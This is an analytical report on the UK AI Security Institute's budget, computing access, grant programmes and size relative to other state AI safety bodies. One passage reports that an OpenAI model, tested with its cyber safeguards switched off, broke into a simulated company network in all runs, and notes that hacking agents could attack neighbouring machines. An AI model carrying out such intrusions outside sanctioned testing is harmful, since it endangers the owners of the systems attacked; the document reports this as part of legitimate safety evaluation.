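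The number of GPUs needed to run a model depends mainly on memory, because the weights have to fit on the chips. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If each GPU has around 100 gigabytes of fast memory, the model needs at least ten of them, and 16 would leave room for the text it is processing. Running 16 GPUs for 30 days uses 11,520 GPU-hours.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on more examples. AISI might do this to find out what a determined criminal could get from an open-weight model after training away its refusals. In the paper that founded the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested research into secure ways of fine-tuning models on sensitive data, and worried that evaluators might underestimate what a system can do. Full fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model, because the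 computer must also store information about how to adjust every weight. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less memory.

Safety research has the least predictable computing needs. Some of it requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies' services rarely offer to outsiders, and some involves training many versions of a small model to compare them. Researchers can usually shrink such experiments to fit the computer they have, but they then learn less about large models.

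### What a test run costs

The best guide to the price of testing a closed model is AISI's work on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its staff built without deliberately including a way in. AISI's cyber team tested three OpenAI models on this network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute's accompanying blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, gives a median cost of $168 (about £126) a run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

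GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The result led the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to tell organisations to reassess their resilience. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At the median price per run, all 12 would have cost about $2,000.

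One technical employee costs about £142,000 a year on the middle estimate, which would pay for about 1,100 runs at £126 each. If AISI tested 30 models a year with 1,000 runs each at this price, it would spend £3.8 million, or 6 per cent of a £60 million budget.

Testing costs more than the price of the runs, because AISI's staff also had to design Zero Energy, have its security reviewed and study what the models did. That work probably cost far more than $2,000. Thesis9 reported that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, so a run without the error might take longer and cost more.

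AISI also could not have run this test as an ordinary customer, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version without cyber safeguards. Governments can restrict access too. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. It is unclear whether the ban covered AISI, but AISI could not have run those models on a British supercomputer instead, because Anthropic holds the weights.

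### Isambard-AI and Dawn

For the other three jobs, AISI's main public source of GPUs is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its first phase consisted of two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge.

| | Isambard-AI | Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £225 million | No separate figure found |
| Processors | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 1,024 Intel Data Centre GPU Max 1550 |
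| Opening | July 2025, after months of early use | Planned for around the end of 2023 |
| World ranking, November 2025 | 11th | 92nd |
| World ranking, November 2026 | 15th | 117th |

The processor numbers come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025), and the rankings from *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025) gives Isambard-AI 5,444 GPUs, which differs negligibly from the department's figure.

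Dawn's cost is less certain. In November 2023 ministers raised the AIRR's funding from £100 million to £300 million and assigned £225 million to Isambard-AI, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. That left £75 million for Dawn and everything else, including the connection between the two machines. Documents also differ on the total. Salmon put the first phase at £250 million, while DSIT expected to have invested about £350 million in the two machines by 2030. The higher figure may include later running costs or upgrades.

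Ministers expected both machines to be running from summer 2024. Isambard-AI formally launched a year later, although the government said that researchers had by then been using many of the AIRR's new chips for six months. Salmon reported that London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the AIRR for the government, still called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure.

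Researchers do not pay for time on the AIRR. They apply for a fixed number of GPU-hours, and the size of the award depends on the application route.

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours for each project | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing software | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
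| Innovator | Larger projects | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science, first call | Research in priority fields | 200,000 to 1 million | None found |
| AI open access | Researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups the fund supports | Up to 1 million | None found |
| AISI | Its own staff and projects | None found | None found |

DSIT's guidance describes the first two routes, and UKRI describes the third, which closed to applications in January 2026. The UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science* and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* describe the next two. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the limit for start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI Fund. AISI can also pass computing time on to researchers who hold its grants.

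### What a share of Isambard-AI would give AISI

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs and a year has 8,760 hours, so it can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. If maintenance, faults and gaps between jobs take up a tenth of the time, about 43 million remain.

The government has not published AISI's share. The table below shows what different shares would amount to, based on the theoretical maximum. The last column spreads the machine's £225 million cost evenly over an assumed life of five years and excludes electricity and staff costs.

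| AISI's share | GPU-hours a year | GPUs in constant use | Share of the building cost, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 million | 54 | £0.45 million |
| 5% | 2.39 million | 272 | £2.25 million |
| 10% | 4.77 million | 545 | £4.5 million |
| 20% | 9.54 million | 1,090 | £9.0 million |

Even 1 per cent would be useful, because it would let AISI run three open-weight models of a trillion weights around the clock, at 16 GPUs each. With 5 per cent it could run 17 such models, or run a few and use the remaining GPUs for fine-tuning and research. But the open access call lets a single project apply for 1.4 million GPU-hours, 2.9 per cent of a year's supply, so if AISI's share were smaller than that, one outside research team could receive more time than the whole institute.

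Competition for computing time has grown. The Sovereign AI fund reported over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total (*We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). Isambard-AI would need nearly 17 months to supply that much, even if it had no other users. Not every applicant will succeed, and some of the time may come from other machines. But the government doubled the start-ups' share of the AIRR in June 2026, and unless new capacity covered the increase, the extra time had to come from other users.

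London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity for its users in the period it studied, but saw signs that demand was starting to reach the limit, partly because of Sovereign AI. AISI is better placed than most users because the government has guaranteed it access. How well that protects AISI depends on the size of its share and whether the share grows with the AIRR.

The abolition of DSIT may also have weakened AISI's position. Until July 2026 the same department was responsible for the institute and the AIRR, so its ministers could settle any dispute over computing time. AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, while the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) published the AIRR evaluation and seems to have inherited the programme. AISI's promised access now depends on an arrangement between two departments, and BIST also has to satisfy universities and start-ups.

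### How the plan for public computing changed

Isambard-AI and Dawn were the first part of a much larger plan, which the government has since partly cancelled and revived in another form.

| Date | AIRR | Edinburgh supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | £100 million | About £800 million, for an exascale machine |
| November 2023 | £300 million, then a further £500 million | Unchanged |
| August 2024 | £500 million withdrawn | £800 million withdrawn |
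| June and July 2025 | Over £1 billion, for 20 times the capacity by 2030 | Up to £750 million |
| Late 2026 | Expansion under way | Still in procurement |

The March 2023 Budget included roughly £900 million for computing, of which £100 million was for the AIRR. The Conservatives tripled the AIRR money to £300 million on the first day of the Bletchley Park summit and promised another £500 million in the Autumn Statement three weeks later. In August 2024, after its spending audit, Labour dropped the Edinburgh machine and the extra £500 million, which together came to £1.3 billion. The two parties then argued at length over whether the Conservatives had ever set aside the money for Edinburgh.

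The cancellation ended plans for the machines that were supposed to follow the AIRR's first phase, just as AISI was expanding its research. AISI kept the computing it already had because Labour kept the first phase.

Labour reversed most of the decision within a year. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised over £1 billion to expand the AIRR and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. This exceeds the funding Labour had cancelled but is spread over a longer period, and annual investment in the AIRR would not pass £300 million until 2029.

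The target is to raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. AI exaFLOPS measure speed on the low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use. The same chips are far slower at the precise arithmetic that scientific simulations need, which is what "exascale" usually refers to. In 2023 the government rated Isambard-AI at just over 200 petaflops, or 0.2 exaflops, evidently using the higher-precision measure. The AIRR can therefore have 21 AI exaFLOPS without including an exascale computer of the kind originally planned for Edinburgh.

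According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a review of the plan's first year, ministers intended to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold by spring 2026. UKRI now offers time on Zenith, presumably the new Cambridge system, alongside Isambard-AI. Six times Dawn's capacity equals 6,144 of Dawn's processors. Even if each of those were as fast as one of Isambard-AI's, the AIRR would have only 1.8 times its original capacity. Nearly all of the twentyfold increase therefore still has to come from new machines and rented computing by 2030.

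Some of the added capacity may come from new types of chip. In December 2026 the government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to the British hardware companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, and plans to install their systems in the AIRR, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). The awards are partly meant to support industry, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) promotes them with a promise of 450 jobs. AISI might benefit less than the added capacity suggests, because researchers often have to adapt their software to run well on unfamiliar chips.

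The Edinburgh supercomputer is behind schedule. The roadmap said it would come online in 2027, but EPCC, the university centre that will run it, was still choosing a supplier in autumn 2026 and hoped to start the service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

Demand may outgrow the expansion in any case. Salmon reported that Technopolis, another consultancy working for BIST, expects demand for AI computing to rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. That is roughly a thirtyfold increase, while the target for the AIRR is a twentyfold increase. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and Technopolis warned that its survey probably over-represented people who already use national facilities. Still, the forecast gives little reason to expect that time on the AIRR will become easier to get.

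### The claim of £1.5 billion

On its "About" page, the AI Security Institute says it has "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of computing in the AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". It does not break down the sum.

The 2023 plans match best. The Edinburgh machine (£800 million), the AIRR's first phase (£300 million) and the £500 million from the Autumn Statement add up to £1.6 billion. The reference to an exascale programme also fits that period. The 2025 plans fit less well, because the first phase, the expansion and the new Edinburgh machine come to over £2 billion. AISI has therefore probably kept a figure that includes £1.3 billion of cancelled projects. By coincidence, the total is now closer to correct than it was just after the cancellation, because Labour has replaced the money.

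Whichever plan the figure comes from, most of the computing it covers does not yet exist. Isambard-AI and Dawn account for about £300 million, a fifth of the figure. The Cambridge expansion adds to that amount, but Edinburgh will have no machine for AISI to use before 2028.

The meaning of "priority" access has also changed. In 2023 the government promised the Taskforce "priority access" without defining it, as did UKRI in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. The term could have meant a place at the front of the queue, a reserved share of the machine or the right to interrupt other people's work. The 2025 roadmap is more specific. It gives AISI and Sovereign AI "dedicated tracks", separate from those for general users and research missions, and lets each decide how to use its own capacity. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament the same month also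 promised "dedicated access".

A dedicated track suits AISI better than the general queue because its staff can start urgent tests without applying for time or explaining confidential projects to outside reviewers. But the roadmap does not give the track's size, and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, said at the time that "more detail is needed". The rules for the tracks also apply to the AIRR, but the roadmap contains no matching guarantee for Edinburgh. AISI's claim to priority on the "exascale" part of the £1.5 billion therefore depends on the old plans.

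No figure for AISI's actual use of the AIRR has been found, though London Economics counted 414 projects from 43 universities in its evaluation, which shows how heavily academics use the machines. AISI has a reason to keep the details of its tests private, but an annual total of GPU-hours would reveal very little about them and would show whether the priority it advertises gives it much computing time.

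None of this computing is part of AISI's budget. The £1.5 billion is the total for building machines that many people share, and is 25 times the institute's planned £60 million a year. AISI does not own the machines, cannot sell its time on them and cannot spend the money on anything else. The June 2025 spending review kept AISI's budget separate from the computing money. *UK spending review*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists AISI's £240 million separately from the AIRR and Edinburgh. If AISI had a tenth of Isambard-AI, its share of the building cost would be about £4.5 million a year.

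### Commercial cloud computing

AISI can also rent processors from commercial cloud companies. Unlike the AIRR, these companies charge AISI for computing time, but customers can rent extra processors for a few days before a model's release and then stop paying. Cloud companies offer newer chips as they appear, whereas Isambard-AI fell four places in the world ranking in its first full year. They also rent out the ordinary servers that AISI needs for simulated networks, which a GPU supercomputer is poorly suited to run.

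No published figure for AISI's spending on cloud computing has been found, nor has any large cloud contract in its own name. AISI may still spend a lot on it, because as part of a department it could use the department's existing agreements, and its bills would then be combined with the rest of the department's.

If AISI had to replace the AIRR with commercial cloud computing at an assumed price of £2 to £3 per GPU-hour, computing time equal to 5 per cent of Isambard-AI would cost roughly £4.8 million to £7.2 million a year. AISI had perhaps £44 million left after pay in 2025/26, so it could afford this, but would have to give up other work. Time equal to 20 per cent of the machine would cost roughly £19 million to £29 million a year, and at that level of use free public computing would be worth a great deal to AISI.

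The AIRR will include commercial cloud services, for which the government has earmarked up to £250 million. It intends to use them mainly for running models and for sudden peaks in demand, while the supercomputers concentrate on training. AISI could benefit through its dedicated track, since running open-weight models fits this intended use. But the £250 million is for all of the AIRR's users, so, like the £1.5 billion, it should not be counted in AISI's budget.

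### Security limits on shared machines

Some of AISI's work may be too sensitive for a machine it shares with universities and start-ups. Its tests for biological and chemical weapons draw on dangerous knowledge, and DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could run some national security tests because the tests require access to "very sensitive knowledge". On a shared machine, AISI would have to keep the questions, the answers and any model fine-tuned on such material away from other users and from the university staff who run the machine.

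Unreleased models raise a similar problem. A company's weights are among its most valuable secrets, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, so companies have good reason to keep them on their own servers. Even with a large share of Isambard-AI, AISI would therefore still depend on company services to test closed models.

Hacking tests carry a different risk because the model may attack the computers around it. If an agent can break into a well-defended network, it would be unwise to run it on a machine that holds hundreds of other people's projects unless the agent is completely isolated from them. AISI may therefore prefer to rent isolated servers or use its own, even when time on the AIRR is free.

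The government recognised the issue in the 2025 roadmap, where it said AISI needs computing "embedded within trusted environments" and promised to build security into new AIRR systems. It has not published rules on what AISI may run on the existing machines. Less sensitive work, such as research on small models or harmless tests of open-weight ones, should be suitable for them. The more AISI concentrates on national security, the smaller the share of such work becomes, and the less money its free computing time will save.

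DSIT, AISI and the NCSC have started a research programme on secure AI computing systems. If it produces a system that companies trust with their model weights, AISI could run closed models under its own control and examine their internal workings directly. AISI would then need many more GPUs of its own, because the companies would no longer be running the models for it.

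## Grants the institute pays out and money it attracts

AISI also funds research by people it does not employ. Beaumont explained in his review of 2025 that AI security "cannot be solved by one organisation". Hiring is one limit because AISI adds only about 38 technical staff a year and many experts would never take a civil service post, but grants can reach them where they already work. The grant holders named in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems.

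AISI also needs knowledge from people who mostly work outside AI research, such as those who understand energy grids, hospitals or financial markets. When it planned its first grants, it argued in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that the risks of AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself.

### From call to payment

AISI has published the most detail about the application process for the Alignment Project, its largest programme. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first send a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget. AISI judges it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then spends about four weeks improving the proposal with an AISI researcher, known as a Research Sponsor. A separate panel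 assesses the full application.

Successful applicants' employers sign a funding agreement, and work should start within two weeks. AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the project has reported on its milestones, but may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. If a project fails, the funders can stop paying or ask for a partial refund, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

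An Alignment Project grant covers all eligible costs, including pay, minor equipment, software, cloud computing and travel. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also lets a host claim overheads of 20 per cent of its labour costs without further paperwork, so a project with £200,000 in labour costs could add £40,000. The guidance excludes training, long-term equipment and contingencies. The award is therefore a maximum, and a project that costs less than planned should receive less.

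### The three programmes

| Programme | Announced | Total | Size of award | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million, of which £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | No figure found |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15 million, later over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 |

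The Systemic AI Safety Grants pay for research on protecting society and infrastructure from the effects of AI. Applications for the first phase closed on 26 November 2024, and AISI planned to award the money in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The grants were for 12 months, according to a notice on a University of Cambridge website. In *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the UK government promised a further £4.5 million for later phases.

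AISI received more than 300 applications and funded 20. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. At up to £200,000 each, the 20 known grants can cost no more than £4 million. AISI's *Grants* page shows no sign of a second phase, so the programme has probably paid out less than half of the £8.5 million headline figure.

The UK government launched the £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025 for work on problems such as the misuse of AI and failures in critical systems. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply, and AISI aimed to decide within about ten weeks of an application. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public contracts, gave 1 August 2025 as the closing date. If AISI awarded the whole £5 million, it funded 25 to 100 projects, depending on the size of the grants.

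The Alignment Project is larger and has outside funders. It supports research into making AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. The UK government announced the fund on 30 July 2025 with backing of over £15 million (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). New partners had brought the total to £27 million when the first awards were made on 20 February 2026. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. If the awards use the whole £27 million, the average is £450,000 a project.

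In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised a second round for summer 2026, but it did not open as planned. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* website listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though AISI still expected to run other academic grants. AISI is not known to have opened any grant call in 2026. It gave no reason for the pause, which came in a year when its planned budget was £6 million lower.

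### Who supplies the money

The headline totals mix money from different sources, and for the Alignment Project most of the split is unpublished.

| Programme | AISI's cash | Partners' cash | Donated computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic grants, first phase | Up to £4 million | No figure for UKRI | No figure |
| Challenge Fund | Up to £5 million | None announced | None announced |
| Alignment Project at launch (over £15 million) | No figure | Up to $1 million from Canada; no figure for others | Up to £5 million from Amazon Web Services (AWS); no figure for Anthropic |
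| Added to the Alignment Project in February 2026 (£12 million) | None announced | £5.6 million from OpenAI; no figure for others | No figure |

Canada's contribution comes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and is reserved for Canadian research. If the sum is in Canadian dollars, it is worth a little over £0.5 million. The other founding partners included UKRI, ARIA and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute were among the partners that joined in February 2026. Subtracting OpenAI's money from the increase leaves £6.4 million from all the other newcomers together.

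AISI's own share is at most about £14.5 million, assuming that it supplied all of the original £15 million except Canada's contribution and added nothing in February. If the £15 million also included the AWS credits, the limit falls to £9.5 million. The documents are unclear on whether it did. AISI told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution" to projects, which sounds like cash, but also that a funding package could combine cash with computing credits. CIFAR listed the credits as something the fund provides "in addition". AISI's share is probably well below either limit, since several other founding partners must have given something.

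AISI says on its website that it has over £15 million in grants. This figure matches the Alignment Project's total at launch, so it may include partners' money.

The project also offers start-ups investment for alignment research. Venture capital funds, not AISI, provide this money, and they buy a stake in the company rather than giving a grant. It is unclear whether the £27 million includes any of this investment.

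### What donated credits are worth

A cloud credit is a voucher for computing on one company's machines, so a credit from AWS can't be spent at another cloud company. A model credit, also called an API credit, pays for calls to one company's AI models. Neither can pay researchers' salaries, which are often the largest cost of a project.

Credits also tend to be worth less than their stated value. Companies normally value them at list price, but large customers often negotiate discounts, and providing spare machines costs the company less than list price. AWS offered "up to" £5 million, so researchers may use much less. If a team had planned to spend £20,000 on cloud computing and receives £100,000 in credits, it saves £20,000 in cash. It can use the other £80,000 to run bigger experiments, but not to hire anyone.

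The credits can matter a great deal for research that needs large models, and some grant holders can also use the public supercomputers. But the credits never enter AISI's budget, and the institute cannot move them to testing or salaries if its priorities change. Adding £5 million of credits to its £60 million would therefore overstate what it can spend.

### Money from companies that AISI tests

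OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon support the Alignment Project, and AISI tests models from some of them. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund and equals 9 per cent of AISI's planned annual budget. An institute that depended on such gifts might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed a donor.

Several arrangements reduce that risk. The money goes to outside researchers, so AISI would not lose any staff if it stopped. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million is a way to fund more projects that experts had already reviewed, and that it has no influence over the selection. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant. AISI also checks for conflicts of interest from the first stage and keeps Research Sponsors off the final panel, because they might favour projects they had helped to shape.

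The safeguards are weaker for the coalition as a whole. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that each funder could score proposals "according to their own criteria", which could have let the founding partners influence which proposals won. Restrictions on publishing results depend partly on who funds the grant, and AISI decides them case by case. Grant holders keep their intellectual property but must give the project a free licence that it can pass on to others. The guidance does not state whether AI companies in the coalition can benefit from that licence.

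The advisory board also has close links with funders and grant holders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that one adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first grants for an AI system designed to be safe. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing winners. There is no evidence that either man influenced an award, but AISI's announcement of the grants does not mention whether Bengio stood aside from discussions affecting LawZero.

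None of the guidance covers the relationship between a company's gift and AISI's tests of its models. But the companies already have influence over AISI because it needs access to their models, and grants to outside researchers probably add little to that influence.

### The share of AISI's budget

AISI spends far less than 45 per cent of its £60 million annual budget on the £27 million fund, because other funders contribute part of the money and the grants may run for two years.

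A better estimate spreads AISI's own money over the time when the work takes place. It needs some assumptions:

- AISI paid for all 20 systemic grants at £200,000 each, for 12 months from March 2025.
- AISI awarded the whole £5 million Challenge Fund, and half the work falls in each of 2025/26 and 2026/27. Early applicants could have started in summer 2025, but the official notice gives a start date of 1 April 2026.
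- AISI's cash in the Alignment Project is £5 million, £9.5 million or £14.5 million. The lowest figure is a third of the launch total, and the others are the two limits above.
- Projects that AISI funds directly last six months from March 2026. AISI recommended four to six months for these, and six to 24 months for the programme in general.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cash in the Alignment Project | £5 million | £9.5 million | £14.5 million |
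| All grants, 2025/26 | £7.0 million | £7.8 million | £8.6 million |
| Share of £66 million | 10.6% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| All grants, 2026/27 | £6.7 million | £10.4 million | £14.6 million |
| Share of £60 million | 11.1% | 17.4% | 24.3% |

Grants therefore took roughly an eighth of the budget in 2025/26. Grants and the estimated pay bill of £22 million would together leave about £36 million for computing, contractors and everything else. Grants would take a smaller share of the budget if UKRI paid for some of the systemic grants.

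The figures for 2026/27 are much less certain, because they depend on AISI's unpublished contribution and on how long its projects last. If the projects ran for two years, the middle estimate would fall from 17 to 12 per cent and the high one from 24 to 16 per cent, and most of the remaining cost would come in 2027/28. New grants before April 2027 would raise the share.

### Money awarded but not yet spent

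AISI has published totals for its grant calls and awards, but no figure was found for how much it has paid grant holders. Because it pays in arrears, that amount can be well below the total awarded. For example, a two-year project with a £450,000 grant that began in March 2026 would have earned only about £170,000 by the end of November if its costs were spread evenly.

In February 2026 ministers described the Alignment Project's total of £27 million as "available". The project's website later described it as "awarded", but neither word means that researchers have received the money.

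Delays may have moved some of AISI's own spending into a year with a tighter budget. AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025. A four-month project that started promptly could have finished around the end of the financial year in March, which may be why AISI wanted its own projects to be so short. The government announced the awards three months later than planned. Unless AISI had let some teams start early, most of their work fell in 2026/27, and DSIT's published plans show no unspent money carried over into that year for AISI.

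AISI appears never to have offered applicants the remaining £4.5 million of the systemic programme, so although the money was promised earlier, it is not owed to researchers. Grants already under agreement are firmer commitments, and the Cabinet Office presumably took on AISI's share of them along with the institute.

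## Whether it is the largest state AI safety body

AISI has called itself the "largest team in a government dedicated to understanding AI capabilities and risks", a line that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quoted in 2025. The Star called it one of the largest and best funded. Published figures mostly support AISI's claim. AISI has the biggest known budget and the most technical staff of any state body doing this work, and probably the most staff overall. There are too few figures to rank the institutes by computing access, and none for China's institute.

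### The figures side by side

Governments often announce funding totals that cover several years, so budgets have to be compared per year. The Star compared a multi-year total of £360 million (about $480 million) in British government backing for AISI with the $10 million that its US counterpart would receive "this year". That makes AISI's funding look 48 times as large, but the ratio is about eight when both figures are yearly.

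The table divides multi-year sums evenly across the years they cover. Its exchange rates are rounded to $1.33, C$1.85, A$2, S$1.70 and 2,000 won to the pound, and its euro rate comes from Transformer's article.

| Body | Published budget | Pounds a year | Total staff | Technical staff | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million planned, before any of the extra £120 million | £60 million | About 200 | Over 100 | 2026 |
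| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, period unclear | £41 million if for one year | Over 140 | Most of the 40 or more in its safety unit | Budget 2025, staff 2026 |
| US centre | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | £7.5 million to £11 million | No official figure | None found | 2026 |
| South Korea | 10 to 20 billion won a year, tentative | £5 million to £10 million | At least 30 planned | None found | 2024 |
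| Singapore | S$10 million a year | £6 million | None found | None found | 2024 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | £5 million | None found | None found | 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | £4 million | None found | None found | 2025 |
| Japan | None found | None found | About 23 | None found | 2024 |
| China | None found | None found | None found | None found | |

AISI's planned £60 million is more than the combined budgets of the US, South Korean, Singaporean, Canadian and Australian institutes, which total about £36 million even at the top of each range. The figures for the smaller institutes mostly date from their first year, and some have probably changed. For example, the website veda.ng reports that Japan intends to double its institute's size and budget, which would still leave it with fewer than 50 people.

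AISI's own headcount is uncertain too. According to Transformer, AISI said in August 2025 that it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It may have shrunk since, or that figure may include contractors and secondees. The Star's "roughly 100 employees" is presumably a count of technical staff. Treating it as the whole workforce would wrongly make the EU AI Office seem larger.

### The US centre and the agencies around it

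The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's closest counterpart. Like AISI, it tests companies' models by voluntary agreement and has no power to block them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brought its funding for 2026 to about $15 million.

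The loan explains why published comparisons with Britain differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which fits $10 million against £60 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, which fits $15 million against £66 million in 2025/26.

The gap could narrow quickly if Congress approved more money for the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million (£21 million) in the 2027 financial year. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre would probably need close to $100 million (£75 million). That is more than AISI's planned £60 million, but less than the £100 million a year that AISI would have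 if its extra money arrived over three years. In November, more than a month into the new financial year, ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million.

The centre has no official headcount. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff, which implies that the centre has fewer than 67 people if AISI has 200. The centre's $15 million budget suggests an even smaller number. IFP, an American think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the budget would pay for 43 people and nothing else. The centre may also be losing some of its most senior people. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its officials would move to the White House, and ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader.

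However, the US government spends more on this work than the centre's budget. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including the centre's $10 million, according to a letter from members of the US House of Representatives (2026). That total is about £41 million, still less than AISI's budget. But NIST advertises the centre's close partnerships with national security agencies, and IFP expects other departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that gave AI tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyber-attacks, as the Office of Senator Budd (2026) noted in a letter.

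No total exists for what all these agencies spend on assessing AI. Their combined spending could well exceed AISI's budget, given the size of the American security agencies, but a fair comparison would then have to include the AI work of GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's claim is about a single team, and on that basis it is much larger than the US centre.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the only known rival in total staff. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds.

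The office's main job is to carry out the EU's AI Act, and it also promotes AI research and innovation, so some of its staff do work that AISI doesn't need. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from technology specialists, who would test models and investigate companies, and from lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, who would handle cases. A regulator needs people for casework such as tracking the deadlines in an investigation, but they don't add to its ability to test models.

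The safety unit is the closest equivalent to AISI's technical teams, which are more than twice its size. A broader comparison would add the regulation and compliance unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the two units' combined staff at 71 in August 2026, about a third of AISI's workforce.

AISI's lead on total staff is less secure. The Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027 if its budget allows, which would take the EU's AI Office to around 180 people. These are probably the same posts that *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described as 38 additional people. If so, the new team did not yet exist when enforcement began in August. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported an earlier plan for 53 more. Some of those may already be among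 the office's current 140. If none were, and the Commission filled every post in both plans, the office would have more than 230 people and overtake AISI.

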